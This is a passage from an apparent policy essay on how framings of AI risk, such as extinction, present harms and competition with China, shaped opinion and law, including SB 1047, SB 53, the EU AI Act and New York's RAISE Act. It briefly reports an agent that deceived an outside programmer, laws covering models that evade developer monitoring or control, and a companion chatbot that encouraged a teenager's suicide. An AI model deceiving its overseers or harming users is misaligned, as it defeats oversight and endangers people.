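They coped by simplifying, and their views clustered around three debates: whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from data and computing power, whether it is a tool or something like a coworker, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. People who discussed the moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, rarely both. Audiences may therefore take in only one side of a balanced message.

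People can also hear a warning without the policy proposed alongside it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may reach investors as "superintelligence is coming", which makes them want to build it. Their example is Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

Some interviewees reacted as Trippenbach and colleagues would predict. One said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely". Interviewees also resisted the present-harm frame. Several blamed biased results on the data, and one insisted, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI". Another compared AI companies to the British manufacturers who bought cheap cotton in India, processed it in Britain and sold it back, ruining the local textile industry. His comparison is a version of the power frame that fits a history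 he already knew, which is part of what Benford and Snow mean by resonance. The interviews can't show how common such reactions are among people who don't work in AI.

### Agreeing, caring and acting

People readily agree with statements that sound prudent, but their support for a particular policy depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. When asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. The ban won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centers likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Campaigners on either side can quote an accurate figure from this survey,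 so it matters which alternative voters were offered.

People may support AI safety rules without fearing a catastrophe. Participants in the first Engagious round backed six specific measures, including incident reports, federal testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general.

Fearing a catastrophe does not make people put AI first either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and about 2% thought it likely and included AI. So roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction named AI, compared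 with about one in 18 of everyone else. Convincing voters that AI may kill everyone seems to do very little to move it up their list of priorities, though worried voters might also doubt that any candidate would help. The November midterm exit poll is a better guide to which issues affected votes, because its respondents had just voted.

At the end of their survey, Battiston and colleagues offered participants a link to a real petition on Change.org. Almost 43% had said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The delay between the question and the link may explain some of the drop. No statement made people more willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by 3 to 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement made no significant difference, although it had increased demand for political action the most.

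The effects on opinion didn't last either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in their policy views. A campaign that relies on wording would have to keep repeating its message while its opponents did the same.

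## How frames pass from advocates into government policy

Because the effect of a message on the public can disappear within a couple of months, many advocates go straight to officials. They place experts in government offices, testify to legislators, seek press coverage, and supply words that officials then use. But a government can adopt a frame's words without adopting the policies its advocates want. In September 2026, for instance, a US executive order directed agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change AI's legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Assessing whether a frame has changed policy therefore requires comparing what a government does with what the frame's advocates asked for.

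### Expert networks and their funders

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group of experts who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways the community recruits people and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from members of the community, and end up at an AI company or a think tank. Ahmed and colleagues argue that such careers guarantee the community a continuing voice in debates about AI. Money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community grow quickly in 2022, and it survived his company's bankruptcy that year.

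The study explains how the network recruits but doesn't measure its effect on any law. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the study to warn about "monoculture". Members of the network rely heavily on trust and reputation, so they may share mistakes that an outsider would catch. An official who consults five of them may mistake their agreement for five independent conclusions.

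The best-documented link to government is a fellowship program. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for technology fellows in key Senate offices. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit the foundation had "effectively created" the year before. Fortune (2023) put the number of AI fellows at more than a dozen across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain tech companies immediately.

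Tim Stretton, a watchdog group's congressional specialist, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon answered that the program doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page for donors, states that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. That fits the account by Ahmed and colleagues, although people who apply for a policy fellowship probably want a policy career anyway.

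None of this shows that a fellow changed a bill. A researcher could look for such an effect by comparing the bills and the questions at hearings from offices that hosted fellows with those from similar offices that didn't.

The network's expertise may also limit the remedies it offers. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on the funders, describes them as concentrating more on technical problems, such as explaining how models work, than on social ones. An official who asks the funders' grantees for advice is likely to hear about model testing before labor law.

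### Hearings and consultations

Witnesses can present a frame directly to legislators. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that AI from American companies serves American values. Leach counts ten industry representatives but gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so industry's share was between just under half and just under two thirds.

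In one of Leach's examples, a senator repeated a witness's claim without its qualification. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses."

Another example is weaker. Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of Nvidia both described AI as a genie out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the image from Dally's testimony. Leach also doesn't count how often each idea came up or compare the hearings with what the senators had said before. The study shows that senators and executives shared these ideas, but they might have shared them without any testimony.

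The hearings also show that a legislator can accept advocates' diagnosis without accepting their remedy. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, testified at the second hearing, where Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. In September 2023, he and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for developers of the most advanced models, so Leach goes too far in concluding that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability kept him from considering limits on the companies.

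Congress also heard other frames that year. In *Game changer*, Wang (2024) studied 2023 congressional testimony and AI manifestos using semantic network analysis, which maps the words that speakers use together. Wang found sharp divisions among several groups, with the "pro-tech" ones emphasizing innovation and economic benefits and the "pro-rights" ones emphasizing human rights and safety. This suggests that Congress was not listening to industry alone. However, grouping rights with safety hides the disagreement between people who fear biased software and people who fear extinction.

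Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers 28 hearings. Ruth Whittaker, who led the analysis, found that over the year lawmakers went from talking about deepfakes and a new federal agency for AI to discussing rules for particular sectors and harms, a shift toward the incrementalist remedy. Technology companies fund the group and have reason to welcome that conclusion, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the analysis.

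Senators also met experts outside hearings, at the AI Insight Forums run by the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Fortune (2023) reported that the forums had 165 guests over nine sessions between September and December. The group's May 2024 roadmap used the language of people who feared an AI catastrophe, citing "potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons the group had formed. But the roadmap's largest request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI innovation, and it left most of the rule-writing to committees.

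Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, which covers Germany around November 2018, when the government adopted its national AI strategy. They coded 6,421 statements by hand (3,762 from a government consultation, 2,081 from parliamentary debates and 578 from newspapers), recording who was speaking and which policy issue the speaker connected with AI. The resulting map links people who talk about the same things, whether or not they cooperate, much like Hajer's discourse coalitions.

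Most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, and paid less attention to civil rights. They also linked AI to issues they already cared about. The Greens connected it to the environment and transport, the far-right AfD to crime, and the health ministry only to health. An advocate who persuades one ministry that AI is dangerous may therefore find that another ministry understands the danger differently.

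Lemke and colleagues also used software to count issues in 4,038 documents, and compared each forum's priorities with those of the strategy. The correlation was 0.90 for the consultation, 0.77 for newspapers and 0.51 for parliament, where 1 would be a perfect match. Firms, business associations and scientists dominated the consultation, but its high correlation does not show that they set the government's agenda. The government had asked for comments on the parts of its own strategy, so participants would have covered the same topics whether or not officials used their responses.

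### News coverage and public discussion

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) made the largest count of AI frames in the press in *Contending Frames*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for four frames. "Competition", which describes AI as a race, appeared 1,702 times, "World Without Work" 688 times, "Economic Gold Rush" 670 times and "Killer Robots" 480 times. In 2020 alone, Competition appeared about as often as the other three combined.

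Imbrie and colleagues worry that so much talk of a race could undermine international cooperation on testing and safety. Their figures are less alarming than the ranking suggests, because more than 97% of the AI articles used none of the four frames. The Competition frame also covers rivalry between companies. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for about 30% of its uses, so the study partly measures corporate publicity. The study also doesn't count mentions of extinction separately, because it used "existential risk" as a search term for the Killer Robots frame.

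*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) analyzes how Fox News has discussed AI's risks since ChatGPT's release. The channel mainly portrayed AI as a danger from China, a vehicle for left-wing ideology, and something individuals should handle for themselves. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism, and argues that it narrows which government responses look legitimate. The first two themes match the White House's 2025 plan, which promised victory over China and removed diversity from federal risk guidelines. But a shared ideology would produce the same match, and Hansen studied what Fox broadcast, which can't show whether officials got their ideas from Fox.

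To find out who leads whom, a researcher needs to know what each group was saying week by week. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Lists of keywords identified three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with China. Schiff then used time-series models, which allow for existing trends, to estimate how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when the public tweeted unusually often (one standard deviation above normal):

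| Subject of the tweets | Change in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

The reverse effect was tiny, about 2% for AI in general. A second model, which estimated effects over the following weeks and included the newspaper, gave the same pattern. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention only on AI in general and AI innovation. The public has no special influence when the subject is ethics, where many reformers expect citizens to matter most.

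The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. A result that misses statistical significance can still reflect a real effect, and the gap between 13.1% and 20.2% is small enough to be chance. The numbers are also small, since 22.4% amounts to one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress. Schiff's "public" is people who use the hashtag #AI, many of whom presumably work in technology. A news event that prompted both groups to tweet could also explain part of the pattern.

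Schiff's most useful finding for advocates may be that Congress took up the ethics and competition frames with no detectable push from the public. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Experts, lobbyists and official commissions are the most likely sources of both frames. All this happened before ChatGPT, though, and the public may have more influence now that many more people use AI.

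### From a board game to chip subsidies

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine traces how the competition frame entered official language. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game of great cultural importance in China. It beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in China in May 2017, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into the space race. By October 2018, *Wired* was writing about an "AI Cold War".

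In March 2021, a national security commission created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt told Americans that the Go match had shocked other countries into action but not the United States. The commission recommended large subsidies for domestic chipmaking. The government adopted this remedy as well as the commission's language, and Congress provided $52 billion in 2022.

Boine points out that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States, and that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time. Boine argues that Cold War language made containment seem natural, and that containment then gave China a reason to race. The sequence is plausible, but the chip subsidies don't show what the frame achieved by itself. A chip shortage had also shut down car factories during the pandemic, so Congress might have subsidized chipmakers even without the Cold War frame.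 The frame's influence is easier to see in the idea that the United States should keep chips away from China, which a shortage at home doesn't explain.

### Britain: from extinction to security

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, with no new regulator. Two months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed disinformation, national security and "existential threats", according to Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023). A writer for the law blog Inforrm thought that claims about such threats had "jolted" Sunak into action and that he was quickly changing his position.

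Cheung (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about British policy in *Generative AI, generating crisis*. The release of ChatGPT and its rivals created a sense of crisis, and framing AI as a threat to humanity led the government to change how it governed the technology. Cheung sees the ability to set this agenda as a distinct kind of power in the digital age, and the evidence from 2023 supports that. In November Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models.

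The vocabulary helped determine which problems the summit covered. EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* recounts that officials behind the summit and a parallel G7 process described "frontier AI" as a turning point in history. The term excludes hiring programs, even those that reject many people. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* complained that this focus made the discussion of regulation too narrow and left out people's jobs.

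Britain's domestic rules changed much less than its agenda. Kuszynski (2023), in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, noted that the government still left AI to existing regulators, each with its own approach, under broad principles such as fairness and transparency. Sunak had accepted the frame's account of the risks and funded research and testing, but he had not adopted the binding constraints that most people who held the frame wanted.

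Even the language of safety did not last at the summits. Seoul, in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, though companies also made voluntary promises there about frontier safety. The February 2025 meeting in Paris, where Vance gave his growth-first speech, was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration. The New Delhi meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit.

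Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Under its new name, the institute continued to work on Sunak's concern, losing control of AI, and ran the test of the sock-puppet agent. The change therefore set back people who worry about bias more than people who worry about a takeover.

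The extinction frame also persisted in British politics. In a July 2026 report on London politicians and the campaign group ControlAI, Fortune (2026) quoted the complaint that companies are "racing towards superintelligence, despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat". The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, has warned of an AI equivalent of Hiroshima in an essay for Chatham House. The only account of her essay among the sources used here is *The Real Hiroshima Risk*, in which eaarthnet, a hostile commentator, accuses her of drawing attention away from corporate power.

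### The European Union: two frames in one law

The European Union went further than Britain by turning parts of two frames into binding law. Boine describes how the EU's AI Act began with the present-harm frame. While the European Commission was preparing the law, AI scandals mostly concerned software that made decisions about people. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool penalized résumés containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority's fraud software wrongly flagged thousands of families, many with dual nationality, and pushed some deep into debt. The Commission's draft therefore imposed safety duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing.

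ChatGPT didn't fit that design, because people could use it for almost anything. The negotiators were in a hurry and had little evidence about the harm such systems might do. Boine writes that they turned to the AI safety community, which had followed OpenAI for years and already had a theory. According to the "scaling laws", language models improve predictably as developers use more data, larger networks and more computing power. If that is right, and more capable models are more dangerous, a legislator can use computing power as a rough measure of danger.

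The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have to assess the risks, try to make the models misbehave, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

Officials began using the camp's language at about the same time. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that the Commission's 2021 list of AI risks didn't include the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement from that May. AlgorithmWatch sees this as a win for the industry's strategy of shifting attention. But the Act imposed new duties on the largest developers, the companies this strategy was supposed to spare.

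Boine's account is the best evidence that an expert network put its own remedy into a law, but it relies on the match between the community's ideas and the law's text, and doesn't trace the threshold from draft to draft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, so the Europeans could have borrowed the method from the Americans, although the same experts may have been advising both.

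Boine's main criticism is that each frame overlooked some harms. A 14-year-old user of Character.AI killed himself after a chatbot persona he had become romantically attached to encouraged him to. Companion chatbots like this need far less computing power than the threshold and don't make decisions about jobs or loans, so they may escape the Act's strictest rules. The danger comes from how well they imitate affection, which neither group of experts had been looking for.

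The two parts of the Act have also fared differently. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. That November, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. Those for uses such as hiring could be delayed from August 2026 until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 until August 2028. By calling the package "simplification", the Commission presented regulation as a burden on business, as accelerationists do, and made a delay sound like an administrative improvement. There was also a practical argument for delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Still, the proposal applied its longest delays to the rules against present harms and kept the duties that the safety community had inspired. In California in 2024, by contrast, bills against present harms had fared better than the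 one on catastrophic risk.

### One word in three governments

If the same law can contain two ideas of safety, different governments may share even less. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. Their software recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other and built a network for each government. They then looked for the term with the most connections, the terms with the best-connected neighbors, and the words most closely tied to "safety":

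| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | Safety/security |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbors | Conformity assessment, certifying bodies, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, marking, content |
| Words closest to "safety" | Health, security, trustworthy AI | Robustness, reliability, risk mitigation | Stability, testing, rights and interests |

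Guo and Zhang read the European network as a system for certifying products, the American one as a way to manage risks in each sector, and the Chinese one as a way to keep society stable. They conclude that the three governments are regulating different things, and that agreement on principles hides this.

Some of the contrast comes from language and legal form. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it was bound to have broad connections. European legislation repeatedly uses the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which may explain why "health" has the strongest tie to safety in the table. The European texts include a binding law, while the American ones include an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. A comparison of three statutes might find smaller differences.

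Even so, a company that promised all three governments a "safe" chatbot might have to do different work for each. In Europe, it might have to document its risk assessments. In China, it might have to test the model, file it with the authorities and label what it generates. In the United States, it might mainly have to show that the chatbot worked reliably for a particular use. None of this work would necessarily show whether the chatbot would resist being switched off.

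## State safety laws and the federal attempts to override them

In 2024, the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Before training their largest AI models, developers would have needed the ability to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill on frontier AI. Supporters of SB 53 talked more about transparency and less about catastrophe. It is hard to tell how much this framing contributed to the different outcome, because the two bills also had different requirements and much else changed in the year between them.

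### SB 1047, its supporters and its critics

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

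Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, called SB 1047 "arguably the strictest AI regulation" and counted ten major revisions. Wiener relaxed the bill in August by removing a planned Frontier Model Division and the mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies a court could order, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary on the sponsors' website.

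People who feared extinction supplied much of the case for California's SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". It also quotes the 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode Justice and an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

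Senator Scott Wiener's own pitch for SB 1047 was much milder. The bill had "Innovation" in its title, and its findings mentioned medicine and wildfire forecasting before weapons of mass destruction. Fortune (2024) quoted him calling it a "reasonable, light-touch bill". In his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, he promised that innovation and safety could go "hand in hand". The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* added that very few developers would have new duties and that many leading ones already did similar testing. Most of the vocabulary people associate with SB 53 was therefore in use a year earlier.

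Some groups supported SB 1047 for reasons that had little to do with its contents. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) reported letters from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the group Fund Her. The bill did not address digital copies of actors, the union's most immediate complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed Elon Musk and Anthropic among the supporters. Anthropic supported the bill only after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions.

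The committee's June list has 21 organizations opposed to the bill, two of which would have accepted an amended version. Nearly all were trade associations, and some, such as the Flasher Barricade Association, had no obvious connection with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce made two arguments that an incrementalist could agree with: the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and it made developers liable for unforeseeable misuse by other people.

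Chamber of Progress, a tech-funded group, used the accelerationists' counterframes. In June it warned that the bill would entrench the largest developers. After the Assembly vote it dismissed the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies", according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The bill still passed, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the final Senate vote, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

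### The veto and the experts' report

Newsom rejected the science-fiction argument. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He objected mainly that the bill judged danger by a model's size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". A large model would also face strict standards even when it did something trivial. Newsom wanted rules that rested on empirical evidence and took account of where people used AI.

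Newsom had accepted much of the risk-focused diagnosis while asking for a remedy closer to the incrementalists'. His stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the veto, because a veto message has to justify the decision to the public. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the vetoed bill had "spooked" Pelosi and other prominent California politicians, who were nervous about antagonizing the industry. In a newsletter, the state's Chamber of Commerce later listed the veto among its "major policy wins" and counted 20 other vetoes of bills it opposed (CalChamber, 2024).

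Newsom then asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticized SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length from the group's June 2025 report. The experts advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people already face from older technology such as search engines. They also recommended disclosure, incident reports, independent evaluation and wider protection for whistleblowers.

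The experts compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and hidden it. If AI companies are also hiding dangers they know about, disclosure is the obvious remedy, and it appeals to people who distrust the companies for almost any reason. MIRI's central worry is a different problem, which is that nobody, including the companies, understands the systems well enough to control them. Disclosure would help less in that case, since companies can't disclose what they don't know.

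### What was left in SB 53

SB 53 makes disclosure the main duty. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then report on each new model they release. They have to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers, and starts planning for a public computing cluster. Much of SB 1047 is missing:

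| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Models with unreasonable risk | Release banned | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
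| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

For a model that barely crossed SB 1047's cost threshold, the maximum penalty would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A violation of SB 53 can cost a large developer at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how good a safety framework must be, but it penalizes companies that break their own. A cautious legal department might therefore advise promising less in the framework.

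The law still covers loss of control. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, and one of the listed causes is a model evading its developer's control. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement probably would not have applied to the sock-puppet agent, because it deceived an outside programmer and no catastrophe was close.

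Supporters of the bill were more numerous and more varied than the groups on the June 2024 list. The committee's list for SB 53 has 56 entries in support, although three of them are versions of Encode, compared with 39 for SB 1047. Opponents fell from 21 to nine. The lists aren't strictly comparable, because the actors and women's groups joined the SB 1047 campaign after June. Even so, the two coalitions looked different:

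| Group | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-focused | For: Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research | For: Future of Life Institute, AI Futures Project, Redwood Research |
| Power | For: Economic Security Project affiliate | For: Economic Security Project affiliate, Tech Oversight California |
| Child safety | None on the June list | For: Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
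| Workers and performers | For: SEIU California, SAG-AFTRA | For: SEIU California, California Federation of Labor Unions |
| Privacy | For, if amended: Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy | For: Oakland Privacy, Center for Digital Democracy |
| AI companies | For, after amendments: Anthropic | For: Anthropic |
| Business groups | Against: California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Against: Chamber of Progress. Against unless amended: California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet |

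The AI Futures Project wants a pause, so it supports SB 53 as a tactical, incremental step. The child-safety groups' support is harder to explain, because the law contains nothing specifically about children. They may have wanted a precedent for regulating AI companies, or to help allies who would help them later. The Economic Security Project used the power frame to welcome the law, complaining that until then "Big Tech execs have had full control of AI".

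Anthropic wrote that SB 53 replaced the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" with disclosure requirements, and would formalize what Anthropic and other leading companies already did. It argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. The law exempts small firms from most of its duties, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture. But it required little new from Anthropic, so the company's support is weak evidence of its sincerity.

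The business groups had changed their argument too. In their joint letter, they complained about trade secrets, a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", and the lack of a 60-day period to correct mistakes. They did not mention science fiction. Whatever their motive, they now took catastrophic risk seriously in arguing against the safety bill, which they accused of ignoring "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

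### Was it the framing?

Some of the framing had clearly changed. Wiener's release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presented SB 53 as enacting the recommendations of Newsom's own experts, and the bill's title emphasized transparency. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) never uses the word "catastrophic," though the law relies on it. The announcement also repeats a figure Newsom had cited in 2024 when explaining why he would not sign an earlier bill, that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

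However, Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue, which makes it depend even more on the developer's size. Its coverage doesn't depend on whether a model makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The business groups pointed out that the experts had specifically cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. A false sense of security arguably does less harm when the law demands only disclosure. Yearly recommendations from the state's technology department may also keep SB 53's definitions current, but SB 1047 had a way to update its thresholds too. It seems more likely that Newsom objected less to the threshold once fewer obligations depended on it.

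The cuts, which the committee attributes to "opposition concerns," continued until a few days before the final vote. Wiener dropped audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and ended whistleblower protections for contractors. Most of what he removed concerned verification, even though the experts' slogan was "trust but verify." They had favored independent evaluation, but their authority was not enough to keep the audits in the bill.

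The politics had also changed. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he could point to the federal AI Safety Institute and the guidance it was developing. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) instead stressed the absence of a federal framework and described the law as a blueprint for other governments. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) noted that the Trump administration and leading Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws. A Democratic governor with national ambitions had more to gain from signing an AI law in 2025 than in 2024.

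Several differences could each help explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. The bills had different wording, provisions and opponents, and by the time of the second there was a new president and AI had improved. The legislature's votes don't help much in separating these explanations, because it approved both bills. The final Senate votes were almost identical, 30 to 9 and 29 to 8, although FastDemocracy shows the Assembly's margin growing from 48 to 16 to 59 to 7. To isolate the effect of framing, a researcher would need a bill with SB 1047's provisions and SB 53's language. The closest example is SB 1047 itself, which Newsom vetoed even though Wiener had promoted it as light-touch common sense. That is modest evidence against the idea that softer wording made the difference. The experts' report may still have mattered as a frame, by letting Newsom sign a safety law as the completion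 of his own project.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York provides a partial check because its bill's provisions changed while its name and sponsors stayed the same. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its main Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, whose later campaign for Congress attracted heavy spending. The act required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers who broke the transparency rules faced penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenses, according to a comparison with SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

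Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The agreed version closely follows California's SB 53. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

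Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California. This helped counter the usual argument for preemption, that state laws create a patchwork of rules, because two large states would have nearly the same ones. The similarity also suggests that both governors wanted to limit what companies would have to do, and would accept a warning about catastrophe in the law as long as it didn't force anyone to stop a release.

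### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

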